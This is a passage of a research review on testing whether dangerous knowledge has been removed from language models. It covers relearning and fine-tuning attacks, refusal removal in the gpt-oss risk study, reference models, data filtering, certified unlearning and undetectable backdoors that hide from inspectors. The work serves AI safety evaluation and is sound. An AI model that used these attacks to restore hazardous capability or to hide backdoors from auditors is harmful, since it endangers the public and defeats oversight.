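The models in the last group regained almost nothing, but they had also become 100 to 1,000 times worse at predicting ordinary text, by the usual measure. The first group regained nothing either, because its methods had barely removed anything. Someone who reads only the last column of the table can't tell a ruined model, an unchanged model and a successful removal apart. Reports of relearning results therefore need to include the model's score before retraining and its performance on ordinary tasks.

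Nor is a large internal change a sign of thorough removal. Among the eight models outside the ruined group, those that had changed most on the hazardous texts tended to regain more. (That is partly because the unchanged models had nothing to regain.)

### Newer methods that resist relearning

In 2026, some methods did much better on the test of held-out facts. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, first asked why relearning is so fast. They recorded a model's activations on the material to be forgotten and found that a few directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along those directions, and relearning reversed most of that change.

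With a simplified model of training, they derived an estimate of how much of the change along direction *k* an attacker reverses in *T* steps:

recovery ≈ 1 − e^(−*c*·σₖ²·*T*),

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and *c* is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same degree. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the calculation that guides unlearning, so that the changes go mostly into the others.

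They combined it with MLP Breaking, which disrupts the output of certain layers, and with CIR, an earlier technique that filters common directions out of each weight update. The table gives accuracy on removed facts before and after the attacker trains on other removed facts.

| Method | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after relearning | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | Cybersecurity, after relearning |
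|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The original model scored 64.0 percent on the biology questions and 57.6 on cybersecurity. With the full combination, the biology score was still close to guessing after relearning, and general knowledge fell only from 65.1 to 64.5. This is a large improvement on the methods that Deeb and Roger tested. Most of the gain in biology came from CIR. Without CIR, adding MCU to RMU lowered the biology score after relearning only from 49.8 to 48.7.

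However, the formula also implies that an attacker who keeps training will eventually recover the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues argue that the training signals along these directions largely cancel out, so an attacker couldn't reliably rebuild them, but this argument also rests on the simplified model. They tested one attack on the model's activations and left prompt attacks and compression to future work.

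Deeb and Roger warned that their test might miss knowledge that a method hides separately for each fact. This warning may apply to MCU, because Xiao and colleagues describe the minor directions as holding information specific to individual examples. MCU may have removed the facts or hidden them in a way that training on other facts doesn't undo. Either would slow down an attacker who has only some of the material, but only removal would stop one who finds another way to recover hidden facts.

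Data filtering leaves much less hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover, although an attacker with the right texts can still teach the model what was filtered out.

### Recovery by accident

Users of open-weight models sometimes restore removed knowledge by accident. They often compress a model to fit on cheaper hardware, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. If unlearning has changed a weight from 0.412 to 0.409, rounding both to two places gives 0.41, and the change disappears. When this happens to enough weights, the compressed model can behave like the model before unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou cite earlier work in which quantization restored unlearned knowledge.

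A method could protect against this by making larger changes, but those do more damage. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, try to manage this tradeoff by changing only the layers that matter most to each piece of text. They report that their method resists relearning and quantization, even after hundreds of separate deletion requests. But they generated the text to be forgotten with another AI model and fine-tuned it into the models first. Deeb and Roger found that unlearning can look more thorough than it is in that setting, so the method might do less well on knowledge from a model's original training.

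Harmless fine-tuning can have the same effect. Qi and colleagues trained the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. They also trained the TAR model on text that its developers had chosen as safe to keep, and its score on hazardous biology largely recovered. They argue that unrelated text couldn't have brought the knowledge back if it had been gone.

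In TamperBench, too, harmless fine-tuning weakened safeguards, though much less than malicious fine-tuning did. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. A company that adapts a model to its own paperwork could therefore make it less safe without noticing. The provider of a fine-tuning service can test every customized copy before releasing it. When a user downloads the weights, only the user can run that test, and most users have no reason to think of it.

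### Does passing a stronger test cover the weaker ones?

In principle, if no one who holds the weights can recover a capability by any means, then no one can recover it with a prompt, because anyone who holds the weights can also prompt the model.

Real tests, though, try only a few attacks from each level. Che and colleagues found that the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of their 65 models. They then compared fine-tuning with private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers who built the defenses had no access to these attacks, which fine-tuning matched or beat on 60 of the 65 models. A developer who ran only the fine-tuning test would usually, but not always, have been right to expect prompt attacks to do no better.

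The first version of TAR is a clear exception. Its developers had tested it against thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but changing the format of the questions was enough to reveal much of the knowledge. The number of fine-tuning steps also matters. Che and colleagues used at most 16 steps and raised the TAR model in their comparison of methods to only 36 percent, whereas Qi and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps and raised a published TAR model above 60 percent.

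Tampering tests can still be useful to a developer who never releases the weights. Che and colleagues compare them to testing a building under a heavier load than it will ever carry. In their experiment, models that gave way easily when the researchers disturbed their activations, deleted weights or fine-tuned them on harmless text also tended to give way to prompts. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked across the models. When the researchers used four attacks to predict the worst result from prompts, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.83 if the four included tampering attacks and 0.77 if they did not.

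The evidence for this is narrower than it would be from 65 independent models, because all of them came from the same original model and most were successive versions from the same eight unlearning runs. The correlations were also weaker for the institute's private attacks, which are the best stand-in for attacks that a developer hasn't thought of.

A method that fails against a stronger adversary may still hold against a weaker one. Fine-tuning reversed nearly all of the effect of representation rerouting, but the best of five prompt attacks gained only two points. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning might reasonably use this method, provided the weights don't leak.

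## What should a model with a capability removed be compared with?

Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that unlearning had hidden, but it can also teach a model things it never knew. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards on any model. To distinguish recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge, testers can run the same attack on a model that never had the capability and compare the scores.

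Deeb and Roger's test of held-out facts also separates the two, but it doesn't suit skills or facts that depend on one another.

### Attacks that teach

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed how easily a test can add knowledge. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors and used Phi-1.5, a small model trained before those authors were invented, so it couldn't have known any of the answers. After they fine-tuned it on up to 500 of the questions, its accuracy on questions about other invented authors rose significantly. One invented author's life reveals nothing about another's, so the model had probably learned patterns in how the questions were written. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might mistake it for recovered knowledge.

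Prompts can carry information too. In one attack on a model treated with RMU, researchers put 100 automatically chosen tokens in front of each question, which raised accuracy on hazardous biology to nearly 55 percent. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to encode enough answers for that score. This shows only that the prompt could have held the answers, and the attackers had built it from fewer than ten questions. But in a follow-up, Feng and colleagues optimized a prompt on a model that had memorized the test, and the same prompt raised the score of a model that hadn't memorized it from 39.9 to 53.8 percent.

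Teaching is a much less likely explanation when the attack uses only a few harmless examples. Feng and colleagues cite a result from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, in which fine-tuning an RMU model on five harmless examples raised its score from 29.9 to 62.4 percent, close to the original model's 64.4 percent. Most attacks fall between these cases, using enough data to teach a model something but not obviously enough to explain the whole rise in its score.

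### The reference model

A reference model never had the capability, and the testers give it the same attack budget as the unlearned model. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, state the condition for success: after the attack, the unlearned model should score no higher on the removed material than an equally attacked model that someone retrained without it. The logic is the same as in the leave-one-out reasoning about census records. A simple way to express the result as a number is

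recovery = (attacked model − attacked reference) / (original model − attacked reference).

Suppose the original model scores 70 percent on hazardous biology. After an identical attack on each, the unlearned model scores 62 percent and the reference model scores 34 percent. The attack has then recovered (62 − 34) / (70 − 34), or 78 percent, of the gap between the original and reference models. The reference model's 34 percent reflects both guessing and whatever it learned from the attack.

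Other measures leave out the reference. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures recovery from the unlearned model's own starting point, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means a full return to the original. A second invented model scores 26 percent after unlearning and 36 percent after the attack, while the original scores 70 percent and the attacked reference scores 34 percent. By that method, the model has recovered 10 of 44 points, or 23 percent. Compared with the attacked reference, it has recovered 2 of 36 points, or 6 percent, because the attack would have taught any similar model most of what this one gained.

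The formula is undefined when the attacked reference scores as high as the original, because the denominator is zero. In that case, the attacker can teach the whole capability from scratch within the budget, so removing it makes no practical difference. Recovery can also be negative if unlearning has damaged the model so badly that it scores below the reference.

A single number also covers only one attack budget, whereas a curve can show results over many. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) plots such curves for a model taught about invented authors. Its method slowed relearning more than several older methods, but less than retraining without the material. The curves all start at zero, which hides any difference in how much each method had removed before the attack. Xiao and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing versions of their models with nearly the same score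 before the attack.

Siddiqui and colleagues worked with small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. They made the models forget certain unusual pictures of airplanes, and accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50 percent. Then they fine-tuned the models using only pictures the models were supposed to remember. With many of the unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures returned to nearly 100 percent, while a model retrained without those pictures stayed at 50 percent after the same fine-tuning. The unlearned models must therefore still have held information about the forgotten pictures.

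The models should be compared after the attack as well as before it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean text and a reference model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. Before the fine-tuning, a tester who could only query the three models would have seen almost no difference among them.

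### Models trained without the material

For hazardous biology, the best available reference models come from the data-filtering experiments of O'Brien and colleagues. They trained one model on unfiltered data and others on filtered data, using the same design and 550 billion tokens of text for each.

O'Brien and colleagues built the keyword list by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, then keeping the 6,178 terms that were characteristic of such papers. In tests, the list caught 98 percent of hazardous documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The strong filter removed everything the list flagged. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text, it used a second model to identify and keep harmless documents the list had flagged, so it removed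 only 5 percent of the documents at that stage instead of 9 percent. The researchers replaced whatever they removed with other text.

The table shows the results before any attack. The multiple-choice test leaves out questions whose answers other models could guess. General ability is the average score on four standard tests.

| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General ability |
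|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Strong filter | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Weak filter | 34% | 27% | 58% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when the answer options were hidden. They stayed above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because they had learned general test-taking tricks or could work out some answers from ordinary biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the best models with safeguards added afterward. Disturbing the models' activations was surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice scores, but it failed when the options were hidden, so it may have improved test-taking more than knowledge.

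Fine-tuning on the 80,000 removed documents that the filter rated most hazardous was a weaker attack than fine-tuning on the same amount of text from the papers. An attacker's choice of data can therefore matter as much as the number of steps, and a reference model is useful only if it is fine-tuned on the same data as the unlearned model.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They suggest that good training data may be harder to get than compute, since the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce. But the papers are free, so an attacker would mainly need to know which ones to choose.

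Supplying the missing information in the prompt defeated the filter. The researchers generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well only when given the abstract. Adding representation rerouting (which O'Brien and colleagues call circuit breaking) prevented the models from using the abstracts, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied abstracts. An attacker with a search engine may find a model that can read a biology paper more useful than one that remembers the facts.

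### What a reference costs

A filtered model is the closest thing to a reference because it differs from the unfiltered model in little except its training documents. Testers can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, then attack both the resulting model and the filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues did this with representation rerouting. When they fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopedia text, the rerouting quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology didn't improve. The rerouted model must therefore have kept its knowledge.

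The filtered model is still an imperfect reference. Its filter missed some hazardous documents, which could help it relearn and make an unlearned model's recovery look too low. The filter also removed a lot of harmless science, and the recovery could look too high if that slows the reference's relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues chose images partly because nobody can draw a clear line between permitted and forbidden biology, or find every document that contributed to a capability. Judging the filter itself would require a more thoroughly filtered model, since a filtered model compared with itself would show zero recovery by definition.

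Training one of these models took about 15,600 hours of chip time, or roughly five days on 128 high-end Nvidia chips. The contract for all the project's training runs came to $476,000. The models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't try to make them competitive. A full reference for a leading model would cost about as much as the model itself, and a developer who had paid for one could release it in place of the unlearned model. References therefore make most sense in research, where a team can test an unlearning method on a pair of small models before a developer uses it on a large one, though nobody can be sure that the result will carry over.

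Some substitutes take less computation than retraining on filtered data. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on all of their generated text and another on only the part the model was meant to keep, then used the second copy as the reference. This takes very little computation, but it tests only knowledge that the researchers have just added. Lee and colleagues took an unlearned model, partly scrambled its weights with random noise and retrained it to copy the unlearned model's outputs. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It took 60 to 80 percent as much computation, which is still far too much for a routine test.

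Newer work suggests that filtering can go further. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a model can still learn from the harmless parts of a document. The study trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trying to preserve knowledge of biology. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. These models were also ten times as resistant to malicious fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

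Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging, but even the largest model was small. The models also differed in training computation by a factor of only about 100, so the 1/7,000 figure apparently depends on extending the trend below the smallest model.

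### Comparing with what attackers already have

A developer can also compare its model with models that attackers can already get. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this for OpenAI before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. They assumed that the attacker had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

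To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. They first rewarded compliance with harmful requests until the model almost never refused. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles. They compared these versions with three open-weight models from other companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's o3, whose weights are not public.

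In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but on most tests its lead was small or within the margin of error. In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test, and the extra training barely helped. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model would add little risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

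Unlike gpt-oss, the rival models were not fine-tuned, so the comparison underestimates what an attacker could do with them. Where a rival still did as well as gpt-oss, that finding is fairly reliable. Where gpt-oss did better, some of its lead may have come from the fine-tuning.

This comparison measures added risk, meaning what an attacker gains from the release, and doesn't show whether a capability was removed. In the first invented example, the attack recovered 78 percent of the gap and left the model with a score of 62 percent. If anyone can already download a model that scores 65, releasing this one adds little to what attackers can do, even though the removal failed. Conversely, the attacked reference scored 34 percent, so if no available model scores above 30, even a perfect removal would give attackers something new, because the model learns quickly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b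 Model Card* (2025) treats added risk separately from absolute danger, meaning whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to what the company defines as "High" capability. OpenAI concluded that an attacker couldn't.

Measuring added risk doesn't require a second training run or a precise boundary around the capability, and it bears directly on the decision to release. Its weakness is that the baseline changes as new models are released. If ten developers in turn release models that each score two points higher than the last, none adds much, but together they raise the best available score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. The comparison also goes out of date as new models appear, whereas a reference model stays valid as long as the test and the attack budget stay the same.

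The gpt-oss study also included a rough check on filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. It hadn't halved those datasets for o4-mini. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data seems to have made little difference. But half of a large dataset may be enough to learn from, and the two models also differed in other ways.

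Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works when developers remove whole scientific domains, but works poorly for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxic language. They add that comparisons are hard because developers' reports often omit how much data they filtered. They also leave open whether larger models, which learn more from each document, will need stricter filtering.

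### Scores by topic

Whichever baseline testers choose, an average over all test examples can hide a large difference on unusual ones. Siddiqui and colleagues found a large difference between unlearned and retrained models on unusual airplanes, but almost none on typical ones. A model trained on many other airplane pictures recognizes a typical airplane whether or not that picture was in its training data. If most of the test pictures had been typical, the average would have made the unlearning methods look nearly perfect.

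The mix of questions can change which method looks better. O'Brien and colleagues give separate scores for the 405 WMDP biology questions they had left out as guessable.

| Training data | All questions | Guessable questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 73% | 43% |
| Strong filter | 40% | 49% | 35% |
| Weak filter | 41% | 57% | 34% |

The strong filter looks slightly better on the whole test and slightly worse on the questions that are harder to guess, though a one-point difference may be chance. The guessable questions clearly make filtering look more effective than it is. The strong filter lowered the score by 13 points on the whole test, compared with 8 or 9 on the harder-to-guess questions, which better measure knowledge.

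Topics matter for the same reason. The biology questions fall into six categories, including the history of bioweapons, the genetic engineering of viruses and the enhancement of pathogens that could cause pandemics. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 of the 1,273 questions concern the most dangerous steps. If an attack raises accuracy on those from 25 to 70 percent and changes nothing else, the overall score rises by only about two points. A developer could then report that the attack had almost no effect, even though it had recovered the knowledge an attacker would want.

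Added risk can be just as concentrated. On three of OpenAI's four biology tests, gpt-oss scored close to at least one rival open-weight model. On the fourth, which covers troubleshooting laboratory procedures, it was significantly better than all the rival models, even before the malicious fine-tuning. Experts based those questions on procedures they had used themselves that aren't available online. Help with troubleshooting may be more useful to an attacker than facts from published papers, so this result deserves more than a quarter of the weight.

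Testers should therefore calculate recovery and added risk separately for each topic and for the most hazardous questions. The reference needs separate scores too, since ordinary biology may help it learn some topics faster than others. The 122 questions that Li and colleagues judged too sensitive to publish would make a natural group, because a tester could report the score without releasing the questions. But small groups give noisy results. With 60 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by a dozen points in either direction, so a useful test needs many more questions on the most dangerous topics than it would have if questions were spread evenly across topics.

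## Can the removal of a capability be proved?

A model that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against an attack that wasn't tested. The Census Bureau avoided this problem, at least in principle, by adopting differential privacy, which limits what any attacker can learn about one person's answers. Researchers have developed a similar guarantee for AI models, called certified unlearning. But it covers only the removal of data, and a model can keep a capability after the data is removed.

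### Certified unlearning

A developer can completely remove the influence of some training documents, called the forget set, by retraining from scratch without them. Certified unlearning instead starts from the existing model and aims for a result that nobody can reliably tell apart from a model trained without the forget set. As with differential privacy, both procedures use random numbers, so each produces any given model only with some probability.

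Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, define the goal as closeness between these probabilities. Let *U* be the unlearned model, let *R* be the model from a comparison procedure that never sees the forget set, and let *S* be any set of possible models. The method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset and every forget set,

Pr[*U* ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*R* ∈ *S*] + δ,

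and the same holds with *U* and *R* exchanged. The comparison procedure can be ordinary retraining, and nobody has to run it.

*S* could be the set of models on which a particular attack succeeds. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attack that would succeed on the comparison model 1 percent of the time can succeed on the unlearned model at most 2.7 percent of the time. The definition limits every attack in this way, including fine-tuning by someone who has the deleted documents, but the limit depends on how often the attack would succeed on the comparison model. If it would succeed there 90 percent of the time, the limit for the unlearned model is about 96 percent. The guarantee is a formal version of the comparison with a reference model, so it protects against an attack only if that attack would rarely succeed on the reference model.

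To meet the definition, Koloskova and colleagues first shrink the trained weights, if necessary, so that their length as a vector is at most *C*₀. Any two models treated this way are at most 2*C*₀ apart, so the forget set can't have moved the weights further than that. They then fine-tune the model on the remaining data, capping the size of each update and adding random noise, which gradually hides where the model started. Once they have added enough noise for the chosen ε and δ, they use ordinary fine-tuning to repair the damage from the shrinking and noise.

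They tested this on image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, removing a random tenth of the training images. The noise reduced the larger network's accuracy almost to zero. Accuracy returned to 40 percent after 10 passes through the data, while retraining took 18 passes to reach that level. They also certified a bigger image model, but trained and unlearned only a small final section. The rest was trained on public data and never changed.

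### What large language models lack

Most earlier proofs require a convex loss, which means that the model's error, plotted against its weights, forms a single bowl. Training heads for the bottom of the bowl, and a mathematician can calculate how far removing a document would move that point. The loss of a large neural network doesn't have this shape, which *SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning, describes as a key barrier.

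Koloskova and colleagues don't need a convex loss, but their noise becomes a problem as models grow. In the simplest version, which adds all the noise at once, each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of

*C*₀ × √(8 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

or about 9.7*C*₀ for the values above. Across *d* weights, the noise has a total length of roughly 9.7*C*₀√*d*, while the model's own length is at most *C*₀. For 20,000 parameters, the noise is about 1,400 times as long as the model, and for 8 billion it is about 870,000 times as long. Spreading the noise over many steps reduces it considerably, but Koloskova and colleagues still list very large models as a limitation.

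Their method also uses the remaining training data, which for a language model may be trillions of words. Many developers would prefer to use only the forget set, but this can make the guarantee impossible. For example, a model that stores only the largest number it has seen would store 10 after seeing either 3 and 10 or 7 and 10. Retraining without the 10 would give 3 in the first case and 7 in the second, but nobody can tell which is right from the stored 10 and the deletion request alone. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves more generally that when many datasets lead to nearly the same model but would lead to different ones after the deletion, no method that uses only the forget set can have both a small ε and useful performance.

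The order of training causes a related problem. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in different orders, then unlearned one dataset using only its own text. The effect of unlearning on a mathematics score differed by more than 20 points between orders. Models that end up so far apart can't all match one retrained model. They also proved, for a simple linear model, that the gap grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps. Their result doesn't apply to certified methods that use the remaining data.

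A proof can also fail when its assumptions don't hold. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, built a test for this. It secretly picks half of a group of training batches, trains a model on that half and the data outside the group, and then unlearns the chosen batches. An auditor examines the resulting model and guesses which batches it once saw. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, they set a lower bound on ε.

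One of the tested methods had a proof only for convex losses. On a non-convex image network, the audit found with 95 percent confidence that the method's ε was above 142.5, a worse result than for any method with no proof. Two methods with valid proofs passed. One of them also passed with ε set to 100,000, where the formula gives no meaningful guarantee, so passing the audit can't replace a certificate, although failing it can refute one.

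### Removing data without removing the capability

Retraining without the chosen documents gives ε = 0 and δ = 0, the strongest possible certificate, but the retrained model may still have the capability. In *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) worked with models that match images of the same person from different cameras. They deleted half of the people from the training data and retrained from scratch. When they searched with an image of a deleted person, the new model still ranked another image of that person first 90.3 percent of the time, because it had learned how to compare people by training on those who remained.

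Barez and colleagues expect something similar with dangerous knowledge, and they describe removal tasks of increasing difficulty. The influence of particular documents is easiest to remove, because a developer can list them. General knowledge spread over many documents is harder. Abilities that come from combining several skills are harder still, since no particular document taught them. A forget set containing everything that might contribute to planning a chemical synthesis would include ordinary chemistry textbooks.

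A model can also lose a capability without meeting the definition. Setting every weight to zero removes every capability, but anyone could distinguish the result from a retrained model.

### Why differential privacy protects the wrong thing

The comparison with the census is weakest on the question of proof. Differential privacy hides what depends on one person's record and deliberately leaves general knowledge intact. That suits the census, whose users want to know how many children live in a county rather than in a particular household. But a dangerous capability is general knowledge, so differential privacy would leave it intact too. The model learned it from many documents and would have learned it without any one of them.

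*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proves that training with differential privacy is enough for certified unlearning, but this guarantee doesn't ensure that a model lacks a capability. Suppose 1,000 papers explain the same laboratory technique, and a developer trains a model with ε = 1 for each document. An attacker can then learn little about whether any particular paper was in the training data. But for all 1,000 papers together, the guarantee allows the probability of any outcome to differ by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰⁰ between training with them and training without them, which is effectively no limit. The model can therefore learn the technique without violating the guarantee.

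The developer could demand ε = 1 for the whole group. That would require far more noise, which would also affect every other group of 1,000 documents, whatever their subject. Koloskova and colleagues tried this kind of group protection on an image task with 100 categories. Even with a much looser ε of 50, accuracy never passed 20 percent, while their own method reached 60 percent with ε = 1. Barez and colleagues write that privacy methods of this kind try to keep out private information "with minimal impact on capabilities."

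Differential privacy suits a dangerous detail that appears in only one document, such as an unpublished genetic sequence, because that detail is much like a census record. An attacker who doesn't already have it would struggle to get it from the model. Protecting a whole topic would mean requiring the model to resemble one trained without that topic. This is certified unlearning with a very large forget set, and it doesn't limit what the comparison model can infer from the rest of its training data.

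### Keeping data out of chosen parameters

Chen and colleagues also offer a guarantee that needs no noise. Their system, MoME, divides a model's parameters into a core and an added branch. Each training step first turns the branch off and updates only the core, using only images that the developer may keep. It then turns the branch on and updates only the branch, using images from the full dataset.

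The proof is by induction on the training steps. The core's initial weights don't depend on the deleted images. If the weights don't depend on those images before a step, they still don't afterward, because the first half of the step uses only permitted images and the second half doesn't change the core. The core's final weights therefore don't depend on the deleted images.

The conditions are hard to meet because data can affect parameters in unexpected ways. Some networks store running averages of everything they process. Training software may also skip an update after a numerical error. If a deleted image causes the error and the program skips the core's update too, the core depends on that image. Chen and colleagues had to change their own code to prevent this. The starting weights also must not have been trained on the deleted images, which would rule out most attempts to apply the method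 to an already trained language model.

The guarantee covers only the core. With the branch on, the model's search accuracy on the deleted people was 99.8 percent, almost the same as the original model's 99.9 percent. A developer who published both the core and the branch would therefore restore what the deletion had removed. The developer also has to know what to delete before training starts.

In tests, the core behaved as the proof predicts. Chen and colleagues used an attack designed to identify training images, tuned to wrongly flag 1 percent of non-training images. It flagged 78.4 percent of the deleted images on the original model, 1.2 percent on a retrained model and 1.0 percent on the core.

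The core is in effect a model trained on filtered data, and Chen and colleagues say that leaving out the second half of every step produces the same core. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues therefore have the same guarantee for every document that the filter removed, provided the documents used to build the filter didn't reach the model some other way. MoME adds a branch that the developer can keep for trusted users.

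### Minimum costs of recovery

For open weights, a weaker proof would still be valuable if it showed that an attacker must spend at least a certain amount to recover the capability. That minimum could not exceed the cost of getting the capability elsewhere, since an attacker can ignore the released weights and use another model.

Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal requires that a model contain no information about the removed knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this absence guarantees nothing about how quickly the model can relearn the capability. The paper constructs a model that has zero information about the harmful material, by two different measures, and recovers the capability in a single training step.

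A toy example gives the idea. Suppose an attacker needs to raise one number, *w*, from 0 to 1. The error is (*w* − 1)²/2, and each training step changes a weight by 0.0001 times the slope of the error. The first step raises *w* to 0.0001, and reaching 0.9 takes about 23,000 steps. Now suppose the developer stores the number as *w* = 100*v*, with *v* = 0. The model behaves exactly as before and still contains nothing about the target. But the error is 100 times as sensitive to *v*, so the first step raises *v* to 0.01, and *w* jumps to 1. (An attacker facing the slow version could also try larger steps, which is another reason not to put much trust in a count of steps.)

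If the weights contain no information about the removed facts, an attacker who lacks those facts can't recover them from the weights. But this may not slow an attacker who already has the right training texts. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a certificate would also have to restrict how the model can change during an attack. Xiao and colleagues' formula for the speed of relearning describes such changes, but it gives an estimate rather than a guaranteed minimum.

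### What inspection can't rule out

Cryptography provides proofs that a task would take too much computation to be feasible, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses such proofs to show that a model's trainer can hide a backdoor from the people who inspect the model. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. A dishonest company can add a backdoor, a secret way to alter any application slightly so that the model approves it.

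If the bank has only query access, the company can use digital signatures. It adds a component that looks for a valid signature hidden in the application, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount, and changes the decision if it finds one. As long as nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, the bank can't find a single application on which the altered model differs from the original. The company can do this to any model, but the proof doesn't cover a bank that can read the weights.

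A second construction withstands even that. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but hides a pattern in the supposedly random numbers it needs. To detect the pattern, the bank would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no efficient solution. The proof for a variant rests on the assumption that sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a faint pattern involving only a few variables in noisy data, is hard. Both proofs cover only simple networks with one hidden layer.

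Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the idea to some deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers mustn't stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The honest and altered models then have almost the same probability distribution, so no one could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets its owner make the model treat two different inputs as nearly identical. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that one of the 2022 backdoors was of little use, because people without the key could do better than its owner.

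If the assumptions hold, no efficient inspection method can work on every network. An auditor who reads all the weights without finding the capability hasn't proved that it is absent.

The theorems imply much less about finding biology knowledge in a language model. They are about hiding a way to manipulate the model's response to an input, not a body of knowledge. Bogdanov and colleagues cite an extension to language models, but it depends on a way of scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use. The theorems also assume a trainer who hides something on purpose. An honest developer who does unlearning badly leaves traces by accident, and a few steps of fine-tuning often bring them out. If the capability does need a secret key, most attackers can't use it. The results therefore matter most when an auditor has reason to distrust the developer.

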